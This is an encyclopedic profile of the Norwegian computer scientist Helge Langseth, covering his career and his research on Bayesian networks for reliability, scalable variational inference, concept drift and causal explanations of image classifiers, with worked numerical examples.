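# Helge Langseth: career, research and public statements on AI

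## Education, doctorate and academic posts

Helge Langseth is a professor of computer science at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim. He works on machine learning and reasoning under uncertainty, mostly with Bayesian networks, a family of probability models that can be drawn as graphs. His first papers, from 1998, concern how often mechanical equipment fails and how well people maintain it. He later turned to methods for large data sets and ways of explaining the output of AI systems. On his English staff page, NTNU's *Helge Langseth*, he describes his subject as "computational structures for helping people" make good decisions under uncertainty. On the Norwegian page, NTNU's *Helge Langseth*, he adds that the decisions are difficult and that some information may be missing. Both descriptions also fit his 1998 work, which typically concerned decisions by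 maintenance engineers with incomplete failure records.

### Posts and dates

The 1998 conference paper *Analysis of survival times using Bayesian networks* lists Langseth's address as NTNU's Department of Mathematical Sciences. He took his doctorate in the same department on a scholarship from the Research Council of Norway. In the preface to his thesis, *Bayesian Networks with Applications in Reliability Analysis* (2002), he thanks two supervisors, the statistician Bo Lindqvist and the computer scientist Agnar Aamodt. From August 1999 to July 2001 he was with the Decision Support Systems Group at Aalborg University in Denmark, whose members, he writes, taught him most of what he knew about Bayesian networks.

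Langseth signed the preface to his thesis for the Doktor Ingeniør (Dr.Ing.), a Norwegian engineering doctorate, in October 2002. *Helge Langseth's Ph.D. ("Dr.Ing.") thesis* gives the subject of his public lecture as the Hammersley-Clifford theorem, which connects the independence relations in a graph with how a probability distribution splits into factors. He mentions no earlier degree there or in the preface, so the doctorate is the only degree with a firm date.

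His moves after 2002 are harder to date. *Helge Langseth's Home Page* lists his posts in order but without years: Mathematical Sciences, then SINTEF, a large Norwegian contract research institute, and now a professorship in computer science. Langseth and Jensen (2003) gives Mathematical Sciences as his present address, and his conference slides *Bayesian Networks in Reliability* (Langseth, 2004) also list it. His 2007 slides for the same conference series, also titled *Bayesian Networks in Reliability* (Langseth, 2007), list the Department of Computer and Information Science, now the Department of Computer Science. If the address on the 2004 slides was current, he was at SINTEF sometime between 2004 and 2007.

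Langseth became a professor at some point between 2004 and March 2019. The 2007 slides show a department but no rank. *Deep learning or probabilities*, a March 2019 talk notice from the Oslo research centre BigInsight, lists him as "Professor in Computer Science". He is now also affiliated with two AI centres, the Norwegian Research Center for AI Innovation (NorwAI) and the Norwegian Open AI Lab (NAIL).

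### What a Bayesian network is

In the thesis, Langseth defines a Bayesian network as a directed acyclic graph together with a set of probability tables. The graph has a node for each random variable, and following its arrows never leads back to the same node. A variable is a parent of each variable its arrows point to. Each variable has a table that gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of its parents' states.

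The graph also makes a claim about the world. Once someone knows the states of a variable's parents, nothing else in the graph says any more about that variable, except the variables downstream of it. Under this assumption the probability of a complete state of affairs is a plain product:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | pa(X₁)) × P(X₂ | pa(X₂)) × … × P(Xₙ | pa(Xₙ))

Here pa(Xᵢ) stands for the parents of Xᵢ. A variable without parents contributes its unconditional probability.

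The gain is that somebody has to supply fewer probabilities. In his 2004 slides, Langseth uses the example of a car that may not start, with six variables: battery, fuel level, headlights, fuel gauge, whether the engine turns, and whether the car starts. If each has two states, a table of all combinations needs 63 independent numbers. If the headlights and engine depend only on the battery, the gauge only on the battery and fuel, and the start only on the engine and fuel, 14 numbers are enough, and a mechanic could estimate most of them.

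The smallest useful network has two variables, a component that may be faulty and an alarm that may be wrong, with one arrow from fault to alarm. Suppose that 1% of components are faulty, that the alarm sounds for 95% of the faulty ones, and that it also sounds for 5% of the healthy ones. The product formula gives the two ways in which an alarm can come about:

P(fault and alarm) = 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095

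P(no fault and alarm) = 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495

The chance of a fault once the alarm has sounded is the first figure divided by the sum of both:

P(fault | alarm) = 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0495) ≈ 0.16

So the component is probably fine. Among 10,000 such components there would be 95 true alarms and 495 false ones, because healthy components are so much more common.

Computing such conditional probabilities is called inference. With two variables it takes a line of arithmetic. In large networks it is NP-hard in general, even approximately, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Langseth notes in the thesis that exact algorithms and random simulation have still proved useful in practice.

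### The 2002 thesis

Reliability analysts want to predict when a technical system will fail and to diagnose the fault after it does. Langseth starts from two difficulties. Failure data are sparse and heavily censored (the record often stops before the component breaks), so analysts have to combine them with expert judgement. Models of repairable systems also tend to become too complicated for the decision maker to follow. Bayesian networks looked promising for both problems because an engineer can read and criticise the graph while the mathematics stays exact. In the 1998 conference paper, Langseth had already built a network to analyse the survival times of mechanical equipment from facts such as environment and maintenance policy, and compared it with standard methods.

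The thesis consists of five papers, each with a co-author. In the one on maintenance, he and Lindqvist try to measure how good a repair crew is. A perfect repair leaves a component as good as new, while a minimal repair gets it running again but leaves it as worn as it was. An older model, by Brown and Proschan, assumes that each repair is perfect with some probability p and otherwise minimal, but it may be impossible to estimate p from failure times alone. If a component fails at the same rate whatever its age, an old one behaves like a new one, so the kind of repair cannot be inferred from the times between failures.

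Langseth and Lindqvist demonstrate this on 24 intervals between failures of the air conditioning in one aircraft. The best estimate of p is 0.01, which would mean that repairs were almost never perfect, but p = 0 and p = 1 fit the data about equally well. A model in which the component does not age, so that p has no effect, fits practically as well as the full model, with a log-likelihood (a measure of fit) of −123.86 against −123.78.

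Their remedy is to use more of the information in a maintenance log. For each event, the log records the failure mechanism, such as vibration or corrosion, and whether the component failed critically or the crew caught it while its performance was only degraded. A degrading component gives off signals, so the model allows the timing of the crew's maintenance to depend on the approaching failure. Each mechanism has three probabilities: that unscheduled maintenance prevents a critical failure, that a preventive repair is perfect, and that a repair after a failure is perfect. In the thesis summary, Langseth calls the two qualities these probabilities describe "eagerness" and "thoroughness". The two men tested the model on data from OREDA, a database of equipment failures in the offshore oil and gas industry, and they suggest that companies could compare the figures between plants. The method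 needs good logs, because every failure must be attributed to exactly one mechanism.

Langseth and Thomas D. Nielsen of Aalborg wrote a paper on classification, for example deciding from a component's usage and surroundings whether it needs thorough maintenance. Naive Bayes, a common and very simple method, assumes that the observed attributes are independent of each other once the class is known. When they are not, it counts the same evidence twice. In the alarm example, suppose that a second alarm is connected to the same sensor and merely repeats the first. The chance of a fault should stay at 16%, but naive Bayes would treat the two alarms as independent evidence and arrive at 78%. Langseth and Nielsen deal with this by adding latent variables, which are unobserved and represent what the attributes have in common. They developed a fast algorithm for building such models from data. In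 their experiments, the resulting classifiers could be significantly more accurate than naive Bayes, and they also outperformed other widely used systems.

Two papers, one with Olav Bangsø and one with Nielsen, concern networks too large to build by hand. A plant may contain many pumps of the same type. In an object-oriented Bayesian network, the modeller describes that type once, as a class, and each pump is an instance of it, so data from all the pumps go into the same probability tables. Langseth and Bangsø prove that keeping this structure makes learning the probabilities faster. They also cover cases where an expert cannot say which class an object belongs to. Langseth and Nielsen learn the network's arrows from data as well. They prove that their method is asymptotically consistent (roughly, that it finds a correct structure given enough data) and report that it is more efficient than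 conventional algorithms. The advantage holds for domains that consist of repeated parts. For domains that only partly do, Langseth and Bangsø propose averaging over several models.

Langseth also knew in 2002 that researchers in safety and reliability disagreed about what the networks' arrows mean. Some used the networks only as a convenient way to build statistical models, while others read each arrow as a cause and used the networks to investigate accidents. His own five papers mainly take the first approach, though he observed that a statistical treatment of causal inference was "starting to dawn".

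### Troubleshooting and the SACSO project

The remaining thesis paper, written with Finn V. Jensen of Aalborg, is about finding faults. It is closely related to SACSO (Systems for Automated Customer Support Operations), which Langseth and Jensen describe as joint work between Aalborg's decision support researchers and a customer support group at Hewlett-Packard. Langseth and six co-authors published the project's main methods paper, *The SACSO methodology for troubleshooting complex systems*, in 2001.

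The task is to repair a failed device at the lowest expected cost. Suppose exactly one of two parts is broken. Replacing part A costs 30 and fixes the device with probability 0.7, while replacing part B costs 5 and fixes it with probability 0.3. Replacing A first costs 30 + 0.3 × 5 = 31.5 on average, and replacing B first costs 5 + 0.7 × 30 = 26. The rule is to start with the action that has the highest ratio of success probability to cost.

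The rule is exact only under simple conditions that real repairs seldom meet. Traditional systems were based on the assumptions that every repair attempt succeeds, that it concerns only one component, and that the user has nothing to report except the results of repairs and inspections. A Bayesian network doesn't need these assumptions. It can also include questions, which gather information without repairing anything. Langseth and Jensen point out that a question adds to the cost at first but may lower the total cost of the repair.

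The SACSO paper dealt with serial systems, in which one broken component stops the whole system. Langseth and Jensen extended the approach to all coherent systems, a much larger class that includes systems with backups. If two pumps do the same job and both have failed, repairing either one gets the plant running, so the troubleshooter no longer needs to find every fault. Because the general problem is NP-hard, their algorithm produces a good sequence of steps but doesn't guarantee the best one.

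Andersen and Hahn, two Aalborg students whom Langseth supervised, studied a shortcut of this kind in a related case, where faults and repair actions depend on each other. In *Beregning af sekvenser af reparationshandlinger til troubleshooting i domæner med afhængige fejl*, they tried to improve the ratio of probability to cost by adding a weight for these dependencies. The weight was useless by itself, and the plain ratio did well in almost all situations. Where the ratio fell short, a combination of the two did better.

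Work on the subject continued at Aalborg after Langseth left. Ottosen worked on a thesis about it from August 2007 to January 2011 and wrote a series of articles with his supervisor, Jensen, including one on a search method for optimal sequences. Cambridge University Press' *Crossref Citations* list for the SACSO paper includes later studies of spacecraft diagnosis, vehicle health monitoring and mobile robots. These citations are weak evidence that the method was used, but they show that engineers well outside customer support had come across it.

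### Early collaborators

Langseth did most of the work from before 2008 with one of four people. In *Research reports by Helge Langseth*, Langseth lists a paper with Lindqvist from as early as 1998, on systems with more than two states, ranging from working to broken. The two edited a volume for a reliability conference in Trondheim in 2002, and in 2006 they published two papers on the maintenance problem from the thesis. One of these, with Bård Støve, introduced the "repair alert model" of how preventive maintenance and critical failures depend on each other. A 2005 paper with Lindqvist, Per Hokstad and Jørn Vatn applied failure modelling to a railway line.

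Langseth and Aamodt worked on case-based reasoning, in which a program solves a new problem by finding a similar old one and adapting its solution. Their 1998 workshop paper was about integrating Bayesian networks into such programs. A year later, they worked with Ole Martin Winnem on using data to learn what a program needs to know to retrieve the right cases. In 2010, Langseth, Aamodt and Tore Bruland were combining case-based reasoning and Bayesian networks for clinical decision support.

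Langseth worked with Jensen on troubleshooting, and they also wrote an encyclopedia article on Bayesian networks for reliability. By 2007 Langseth was presenting the method to reliability engineers generally. *Bayesian networks in reliability* (Langseth and Portinale, 2007) reviewed the properties that make the networks suitable for such work. His keynote that year was subtitled "The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly", and he listed the labour of building complex quantitative models under "the Bad". On his publication list, he says of the keynote and its accompanying paper that "the slides are nice, but the paper was more of a rush-job".

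Of his Aalborg collaborators, Langseth worked with Nielsen the longest. The networks in Langseth's thesis were discrete, with a fixed set of states for each variable, but much of what engineers measure, such as time, temperature and pressure, is continuous. Langseth listed continuous variables among the method's "apparent shortcomings" in his 2004 slides. By 2007 he and Nielsen were working on that problem with two new co-authors, Rafael Rumí and Antonio Salmerón.

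## Research on probabilistic models and large data sets

In the two decades after his thesis, Langseth worked on problems that its discrete networks did not cover: continuous measurements, data sets too large for one computer, and data whose source changes over time. He did most of this work with Nielsen in Aalborg and with Salmerón's group at the University of Almería in Spain. The main obstacle was computation, because the probabilities that follow from a more realistic model are often impossible to calculate exactly.

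### Latent classification models

Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that Langseth and Nielsen had already tried to improve in the thesis, assumes that attributes are independent within each class, so it double-counts evidence when they are related. For example, two thermometers on the same pump both read high on a warm day even if the pump is healthy. In *Latent Classification Models* (2005), Langseth and Nielsen tried to relax this assumption and a second one, that every attribute follows a distribution from one particular family.

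Their model has latent variables between the class and the attributes. Langseth and Nielsen (2009), in *Latent Classification Models for Binary Data*, give its core as one equation:

T = WX + ε

T is the list of attributes, X a list of latent variables that is usually shorter, W a table of weights, and ε independent noise in each attribute. The class affects only X, which has its own means and variances in each class. Attributes that depend on the same latent variable rise and fall together, even within a class. If the latent temperature of the pump has variance 1 within a class and each of two thermometers adds noise of variance 0.1, their readings have a correlation of 1/1.1, or about 0.91, whereas naive Bayes assumes zero.

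One could instead estimate a separate covariance for every pair of attributes, but that takes a lot of data. With 20 attributes, each class would need a table of 210 distinct numbers. With two latent variables, all the classes share 40 weights and 20 noise variances, and each class adds only two variances of its own. Langseth and Nielsen consider this an advantage because a model with few parameters is less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data. The full model mixes several such equations, so a class can consist of several clusters.

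In 2005 they reported that the model was significantly more accurate than other probabilistic classifiers. This claim does not cover classifiers of other kinds. In *Classification Using Hierarchical Naïve Bayes Models* (2006), Langseth and Nielsen reported a similar gain for the related classifier from the thesis.

The 2009 paper extends the model to attributes with only two values, such as black and white pixels. The latent variables determine the log-odds that a pixel is black. The probability of an image then involves an integral with no exact solution, so Langseth and Nielsen replaced the part that prevents one with a simpler function that never exceeds it. They trained the model on handwritten digits of 16 × 16 pixels, with 0 and 1 as one class and 6 and 7 as the other. Several of the new images they generated from the simple version were unreadable, but a mixture of two components did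 better. In a similar model, the components came to represent individual digits, although the labels gave only the class.

They also proved that the mixture version can approximate any joint distribution of a class and binary attributes as closely as one likes. The result is of little practical help because the proof uses one component for every possible combination of attributes, which means 2²⁵⁶ components for images of 256 pixels.

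The 2005 paper by Langseth and Nielsen on the original model has 13 citations in Scopus, a database of research literature, according to Aalborg University's entry for the paper. Zhong, Langseth and Nielsen (2013) also treated the monitoring of industrial safety as classification, since engineers often can't measure directly whether a system is stable and must infer it from indirect signs. Researchers in the wider field have since replaced the linear step WX with neural networks.

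### Mixtures of truncated basis functions

Inference in a discrete network involves multiplying tables and summing their entries, which always produces another table. With continuous variables, the sums become integrals, which may have no exact formula. *Probabilistic Models with Deep Neural Networks* (Masegosa, Cabañas and colleagues, 2019), a survey Langseth co-wrote, notes that the early exact algorithms mainly handled discrete variables and normal distributions with linear relations.

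Hybrid networks, which contain both discrete and continuous variables, easily fall outside those limits. For example, an alarm may be more likely to sound the hotter a machine gets. If the temperature has a normal distribution and the chance of an alarm follows an S-shaped logistic curve, there is no exact formula even for the overall probability of an alarm. An engineer can divide the temperature into bands and treat it as discrete, but wide bands lose information and narrow ones make the tables very large.

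Langseth, Nielsen, Rumí and Salmerón looked for a family of densities that stays within itself during the calculation. Until 2010 they worked on mixtures of truncated exponentials. Their 2012 paper *Mixtures of Truncated Basis Functions* puts such densities in a more general form:

f(x) = a₀ψ₀(x) + a₁ψ₁(x) + … + aₖψₖ(x), for x within a bounded interval

The basis functions ψ are, for example, powers of x or exponentials. The weights a keep f from going negative and make the total area under it 1. "Truncated" means that the formula applies only within a given interval. More terms allow a closer fit to the true density.

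The form is useful because inference needs only a few operations, and multiplying or integrating polynomials gives another polynomial. Exponentials behave in much the same way, since eᵃˣ × eᵇˣ = e⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ˣ. Suppose that temperature, on a scale from 0 to 1, has density 2x, and that the alarm sounds with probability x². The product is 2x³, and its integral from 0 to 1 gives a probability of 0.5 for an alarm. Dividing the product by 0.5 gives the density of the temperature after an alarm, 4x³, which is also a polynomial. The expected temperature rises from 0.67 to 0.8.

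These steps are exact, but they apply to an approximation of the original network. They also take more computation as the calculation goes on. Multiplying two polynomials of degree 5 gives one of degree 10, and a large network needs many multiplications. If a variable's range is split into intervals, each with its own formula, the number of pieces can grow too. The method removes the integrals that have no formula, but exact inference in large networks remains hard.

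Langseth put Matlab code for the method online. In 2014 he, Salmerón, Nielsen and Inmaculada Pérez-Bernabé published a longer paper on learning the densities from data. He also worked with David Marquez and Martin Neil on a competing 2013 method that adjusts the bands of a discretised variable during the calculation. The group still uses the truncated functions, and NTNU's publication list includes a 2022 paper on them, *A Reparameterization of Mixtures of Truncated Basis Functions and its Applications*. For very large data sets, however, Langseth and his co-authors mostly turned to approximate inference.

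### Variational inference and the AMIDST toolbox

Variational inference looks for the best approximation within a simple family of distributions. It suits large models because it turns an integral that nobody can solve into a search for a maximum. Masegosa and colleagues start from this identity:

ln p(x) = L(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

Here p(x) is the probability of the observed data, and q is the approximation. The last term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from the true distribution of the unknown quantities given the data. It is never negative, so L is a lower bound on ln p(x). Because ln p(x) does not depend on q, every increase in L reduces the divergence by the same amount, and a computer can improve the approximation without calculating the true distribution.

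The usual simplification is to let q treat the unknown quantities as independent of each other, which makes the search fast but discards some of what the data reveal about how they are related. For models in the conjugate exponential family, which includes many standard distributions, each step of the search then has an exact formula. For the parameters that all records share, it is

λ = α + E[t(x₁, Z₁)] + … + E[t(xₙ, Zₙ)]

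where λ describes the current estimate, α the starting assumptions, and each remaining term the contribution of one record. Zᵢ is the latent part of record i, so the formula uses an expected value.

Because the formula is a sum, many computers can share the work. Each one adds up the contributions of the records it holds and sends the total to a master computer. If one machine finds 300 loan defaults among 10,000 customers and another finds 500 among 20,000, the master computer can add these counts to get 800 defaults among 30,000 customers, without the individual records. In a model with latent variables, the contributions depend on λ, so the computers repeat the process until the estimates settle. The result is the same as if one computer had processed all the records. Stochastic variational inference, a popular alternative, uses a small random sample of records at each step, so each step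 takes less computation but is noisier.

Langseth and six co-authors presented their version, *d-VMP: Distributed Variational Message Passing*, in 2016. Message passing organises the calculation along the network by having neighbouring variables exchange summary statistics, so the computer can use the independence relations in the graph. A journal paper on using computing clusters followed in 2017.

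This research belonged to AMIDST, a project funded by the European Union's Seventh Framework Programme. *Bayesian Models of Data Streams with Hierarchical Power Priors* (Masegosa, Nielsen and colleagues, 2017), which came partly out of the project, lists author addresses at Almería, NTNU, Aalborg and the Aalborg company Hugin Expert. The project's researchers released their methods in the AMIDST Toolbox, an open-source package written in Java. Finance was a recurring application, and several of the group's papers deal with credit risk.

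The project appears to be over, although someone may still maintain the code. Langseth describes his work on it in the past tense on his home page, and NTNU's list has no paper on the toolbox after 2019. By 2019 researchers could also choose newer tools such as Google's Edward2 and Uber's Pyro, which build on deep learning software and accept models that contain neural networks.

### Learning how fast to forget

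The process that generates a stream of data can change, which researchers call concept drift. Old records then become misleading, and adding more computers does not solve the problem. A program that gives all records equal weight adapts more and more slowly as they accumulate, while one that discards old records too quickly loses useful information when the process has not changed.

Masegosa, Nielsen and colleagues start from an older method, the power prior. Before each new batch of data, it mixes the previous estimate with the original, uninformed assumptions:

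starting point for batch t = ρ × λₜ₋₁ + (1 − ρ) × α

The retention factor ρ ranges from 0, where the method starts afresh, to 1, where it keeps everything. With ρ = 0.9, a batch has 90% of its weight after one step, 81% after two, and about 35% after ten. The weights of all batches add up to at most 1/(1 − ρ), so the estimate never rests on more than the equivalent of ten full batches at ρ = 0.9, or a hundred at ρ = 0.99.

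The researchers tested this on artificial data with 100 yes-or-no observations per batch. The true share of "yes" was 20% for 30 batches, then 50% for 30, then 80% for 40. Ten batches after the first change, the formula with ρ = 0.9 gives an estimate of about 40%, compared with 27.5% without forgetting. A lower ρ would adapt faster but make the estimate less stable while the true share stays the same. In the older methods, the user had to choose this factor in advance.

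The 2017 method treats ρ as another unknown quantity, with its own probability distribution in every batch. Its update compares the new estimate with the two ingredients of the mixture:

ω = KL(new ‖ uninformed) − KL(new ‖ previous) + γ

expected ρ = 1/(1 − e⁻ω) − 1/ω

The constant γ was 0.1 in the experiments. If the new estimate is much closer to the previous one than to the uninformed assumptions, ω is large and positive, and the method keeps most of the information from past data. An ω of 10 gives an expected ρ of 0.90. If the previous estimate fits worse than the uninformed assumptions, ω is negative, and an ω of −10 gives an expected ρ of 0.10. Since ρ also affects the new estimate, the program updates ρ and the estimate in turn.

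Making ρ uncertain takes the model outside the conjugate exponential family, so the exact formulas no longer apply directly. Masegosa, Nielsen and colleagues solved this with a second, slightly lower bound on L. They proved that the updates for all the other quantities stay the same, so the method is about as fast as before. In a further version, each parameter has its own ρ, because one part of a process may change while another does not.

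On the artificial data, the learned factor fell sharply at both changes, and the estimates almost matched the true values. The results of the three tests on real data were less one-sided. The scores below measure how much probability each method assigned to records the researchers held back, with scores closer to zero being better.

| Data | No forgetting | Fixed ρ = 0.9 | Fixed ρ = 0.99 | One learned ρ | A learned ρ per parameter |
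|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian electricity market | −44.91 | −43.92 | −44.80 | −40.06 | −40.03 |
| GPS tracks | −1.93 | −1.89 | −1.92 | −1.86 | −1.74 |
| Bank customers | −19.84 | −19.05 | −19.78 | −19.83 | −19.40 |

The electricity market hardly changed in the first nine months, then drifted in ways that only models with learned factors could track. Separate factors made a real difference in the GPS data, where some parameters changed from hour to hour while others were stable. With a single learned factor, the model ended up with no drift at all.

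The fixed factor of 0.9 gave the best results on the financial data, which covered about 50,000 customers over 62 months. Masegosa, Nielsen and colleagues explain that the drift in these data was small and steady, and that the user would have had to know the right factor beforehand, since 0.99 did worse than separate learned factors. This defence is fair but rests on three data sets. The method is useful because it saves the user a difficult choice, though it will not always beat a good guess. Five of the six researchers returned to the subject in 2020 with *Variational Inference over Nonstationary Data Streams for Exponential Family Models*, and a case study of drift in the financial sector appeared the same year.

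### The 2021 survey and deep learning

The methods for clusters and data streams depended on the conjugate exponential family. According to a 2021 survey by Masegosa, Cabañas and colleagues in the journal *Entropy*, most work on probabilistic models had the same restriction until about 2010, which confined researchers to linear relations between variables. Neural networks handle non-linear relations well, such as those between the pixels of a photograph. The survey explains how to put them inside probabilistic models, and the group also published code for its examples.

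The survey's main example begins with principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise many measurements in a few numbers. Its probabilistic version is closely related to the latent classification model, since both generate observations from latent variables by a linear equation plus noise. A variational autoencoder replaces the linear equation with a neural network. The survey compares the two approaches on images of the handwritten digits 1, 2 and 3, with two latent variables for each image. The linear model did not separate the digits clearly, and a network with one hidden layer of 100 units did noticeably better.

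With a neural network inside the model, the exact update formulas no longer work. The computer can still increase L if it can estimate the slope from random samples, but the samples depend on the quantities it is adjusting. One solution is to rewrite each random variable as a fixed formula applied to independent noise. For example, a normal variable Z with mean μ and variance 1 becomes μ + ε, where the distribution of ε doesn't depend on μ. If the error is (Z − 5)², the slope of its average with respect to μ is the average of 2(μ + ε − 5), which is 2(μ − 5). At μ = 3 the slope is −4, so raising μ reduces the average error.

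Another estimator, the score function, gives the same slope on average and also works for distributions that can't be rewritten this way. However, its estimates are noisier. In this example at μ = 3, single-sample estimates have a variance of 87, compared with 4 for the rewritten version. Masegosa, Cabañas and colleagues therefore treat the score function mainly as a fallback. Both estimators work with the automatic differentiation in ordinary deep learning software, so researchers no longer have to derive new update equations for every model.

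The survey mainly reviews other people's work, such as the variational autoencoder, which Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced in 2013. Langseth used such models in a 2023 paper on fair recommendations for new users. He has also continued to collaborate with Almería. In 2024 and 2025, he, Salmerón and Rafael Cabañas published work with Anna Rodum Bjøru on computing answers to causal questions.

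## Research on explaining and testing AI systems

Nobody can read a deep neural network the way an engineer can read the graph of a Bayesian network. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) try to make up for this with methods that show people why a system gave a certain output. In 2010, according to NTNU's publication list, Langseth, Anders Kofod-Petersen and Aamodt published a paper on explanations in Bayesian networks. Most of Langseth's work on explanation is much more recent, and doctoral students led a good part of it.

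The systems in these studies are image classifiers, agents that learn by trial and error, recommender systems and medical prediction models. None of the studies tested a large language model, although one used such a model as a tool.

### Structural causal models

One can use a Bayesian network to calculate how likely a grey-haired person is to be old. People who want an explanation often ask instead whether a particular man would have had grey hair if he had been old. This question is counterfactual because it concerns a change that did not happen. Answering it requires a structural causal model, a set of equations describing how each variable follows from its causes and from unobserved background factors.

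Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, give an example from a model of people's faces:

grey hair = f(gender, age, u)

Here u stands for all other influences, and each value of u selects one rule. Gender and age each have two values in this model, giving four combinations and 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. Bjøru and colleagues gave five of these rules nonzero probabilities, chosen to fit a collection of celebrity photographs.

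| Rule | Probability |
|---|---|
| Never grey | 0.774 |
| Grey if male and old | 0.151 |
| Grey if old | 0.071 |
| Grey if male or old | 0.003 |
| Always grey | 0.001 |

The last two rules can't apply to a young man without grey hair, since he would already be grey under them. The other three have a total probability of 0.996. If he were old, he would be grey under the second and third rules, which together have probability 0.222. The probability that he would be grey if he were old is therefore 0.222/0.996, or about 22%.

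The photographs do not fully determine these rules, because no photograph shows the same man at both ages. In the model, 0.4% of young men have grey hair. Under the five rules, such a man would certainly be grey if he were old. Bjøru and colleagues made the sensible assumption that nobody is grey only while young, but a model without that assumption can fit the photographs equally well. In such a model, the same man could certainly not be grey if he were old, so the probability can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For the man without grey hair, the assumption hardly matters, and the probability stays between 22.3% and 22.7%.

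### Computing bounds by divide and conquer

Bjøru, Cabañas, Langseth and Salmerón (2024) set out to compute intervals of this kind. *A Divide and Conquer Approach for Solving Structural Causal Models* treats these models as an extension of Bayesian networks for which the usual algorithms are not sufficient. Their method is for counterfactual questions where the analyst knows which variables affect which, but not the exact rules.

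The number of possible rules makes the problem difficult. A two-valued variable with two such causes has 16 possible rules, one with three has 256, and one with five has more than four billion. *Efficient Computation of Counterfactual Bounds* (2023), which Cabañas co-wrote, proves that the problem is NP-hard even when the causal graph has a very simple shape. An older method by Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl gives exact bounds but is feasible only for very small models. The 2023 method instead searches repeatedly from different starting points. Each search finds one answer compatible with the data, and the lowest and highest answers form an approximate interval. This interval can be too narrow because the searches may miss the extremes.

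Bjøru and her co-authors divide the model into smaller ones that they can solve exactly, then combine the results. In the example of the grey-haired young man, a small model that leaves out the "grey only while young" rules gives an answer of 1, and one that leaves out the rules under which a man is grey at any age gives 0. Each small model has a single solution, and together they give the full interval from 0 to 1 without a search through all the possible mixtures of rules.

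In their 2024 experiments, Bjøru and colleagues obtained bounds with lower error than existing methods and used fewer computing resources. The journal article, *Divide and Conquer for Causal Computation*, followed in 2025 (Bjøru, Cabañas and colleagues, 2025). The original method assumes that the background factors of different variables are independent. In November 2025 the same four researchers extended it to models without this assumption, in *Causal computations in Semi Markovian Structural Causal Models using divide and conquer* (Bjøru, Cabañas and colleagues, 2025). The extension matters in practice because a hidden factor, such as income, may affect both a patient's treatment and their health.

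A faster method reduces only the amount of computation. If the data are compatible with every answer from 0 to 1, the method still gives that whole interval, and only more knowledge about the causes can narrow it.

### Explanations in terms of concepts

Bjøru wrote her doctoral thesis, *Causal Post-hoc Explainable AI*, under Langseth, Inga Strümke and Kerstin Bach. Post-hoc methods explain a system after it has been trained, without changing it. The four also wrote a systematic review, *Causal Post-hoc XAI*, published in the journal *Machine Learning* in July 2026. They sort the methods into three groups. Observational methods don't use a causal model. Internally causal methods measure how the system's direct inputs, such as pixels, affect its output. Externally causal methods measure the effect of things in the world that people have words for, such as hair colour. They consider the last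 group the most promising for explanations that are both reliable and understandable. This is a judgement about where research should go, and a literature review can't show that such explanations work. Three of the reviewers also had a stake in the judgement because they were developing a method of this kind.

Bjøru, Strümke and Langseth published *A framework for causal concept-based model explanations* (2026) with two more NTNU colleagues, Jacob Lysnæs-Larsen and Oskar Jørgensen. Bjøru managed the project and did much of the analysis and programming, while Langseth wrote the original draft and supervised with Strümke. In the paper, the team points to gaps in earlier methods that it wanted to fill. One method could estimate only average effects, others depended on assumptions such as linearity, and another worked only if the system's inputs were already meaningful concepts.

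Their framework has three parts: the classifier, a causal model of the concepts, and an image generator that can redraw a photograph with different concepts. To explain why the classifier's output for a woman is "young", a program changes her age to "old" in the causal model and calculates how likely each combination of the other concepts then is. The generator draws a picture for each combination, and the program runs the classifier on all of them. The result is a weighted sum:

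P(output becomes "old") = Σ P(combination, given the original picture and the change) × [1 if the output for that combination is "old", otherwise 0]

Bjøru and colleagues call this the probability of sufficiency, since it measures whether the change would be enough to alter the output.

They tested the framework on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes. One classifier sorted people into young and old, another into attractive and not attractive, and both were right more than 80% of the time. In one example, a young woman wears makeup but has neither glasses nor grey hair. When the generator made her old and changed nothing else, the classifier still labelled her young. It labelled her old only if she also had grey hair, glasses or both. The explanation is therefore roughly that if this woman had been old, the classifier would have labelled her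 old with a probability of 12%.

The rules for grey hair account for most of that figure. The probability that a young woman without grey hair would have it in old age is 0.074/0.999, or 7.4%, so glasses without grey hair account for the remaining 4.7 percentage points. A method that treats the concepts as independent gives 0%, because it would leave her hair and glasses as they are. Without the researchers' assumptions about the rules, the answer is between 12.1% and 13.8%. The low figure suggests that the classifier does not use other signs of age in her face, although the generator may also have made those signs too faint.

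The framework can also describe how a classifier treats a whole group. Among 1,505 people without grey hair whom the classifier had labelled young, grey hair alone would have changed the output to "old" for 31.8% (58.0% of the men and 18.1% of the women). Glasses alone made almost no difference, at 0.2%. A developer could use such numbers to look for bias before releasing a system. However, Bjøru and colleagues note that the generated pictures with grey hair were comparatively poor, presumably because the data include few grey-haired people, so flaws in the pictures may have caused some of the changes.

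The results for the second classifier differ sharply from those of an established method, TCAV. A TCAV score is the share of pictures for which shifting the network's internal representation slightly towards a concept raises the score for "attractive". Arched eyebrows had the highest TCAV scores, 0.995 for women and 0.977 for men. Yet when the generator gave arched eyebrows to young people whom the classifier had labelled unattractive, the label changed for only 3.4% of the women and 0.3% of the men. Bjøru and colleagues suspect that TCAV picks up other features that tend to occur together with arched eyebrows. TCAV also counts every increase in the score, however small, while the probability of sufficiency counts only changes of label. Both results could be correct, and the experiment had no known right answer to compare them with.

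The researchers also compared their explanations with Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the parts of a picture that matter most for the output. For one man, the map in the 2025 preprint highlights the chin. In the 2026 version, where the researchers replaced the photographs with copies from their generator for copyright reasons, it highlights the area around the eyes and one ear. This difference is an argument against relying on heat maps. It is also a problem for the framework, because its explanations depend on pictures from the same generator, and the classifier evidently processes the copies somewhat differently from the originals.

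The causal model also has limits. The researchers used a large language model only to choose the direction of the arrows between concepts. Bjøru and colleagues concede that one arrow, from gender to smiling, may not represent a true causal process, but defend it as shorthand for the effect of social expectations. They checked by eye whether the generator changed only the intended concepts, and they trained it on the same photographs as the classifiers, so both may have learned the same biases. They did not test whether people understand the explanations, and they list user studies as future work. The study shows that the calculations can be carried out on one image data set, but its numbers depend on assumptions that must be checked again for each new use.

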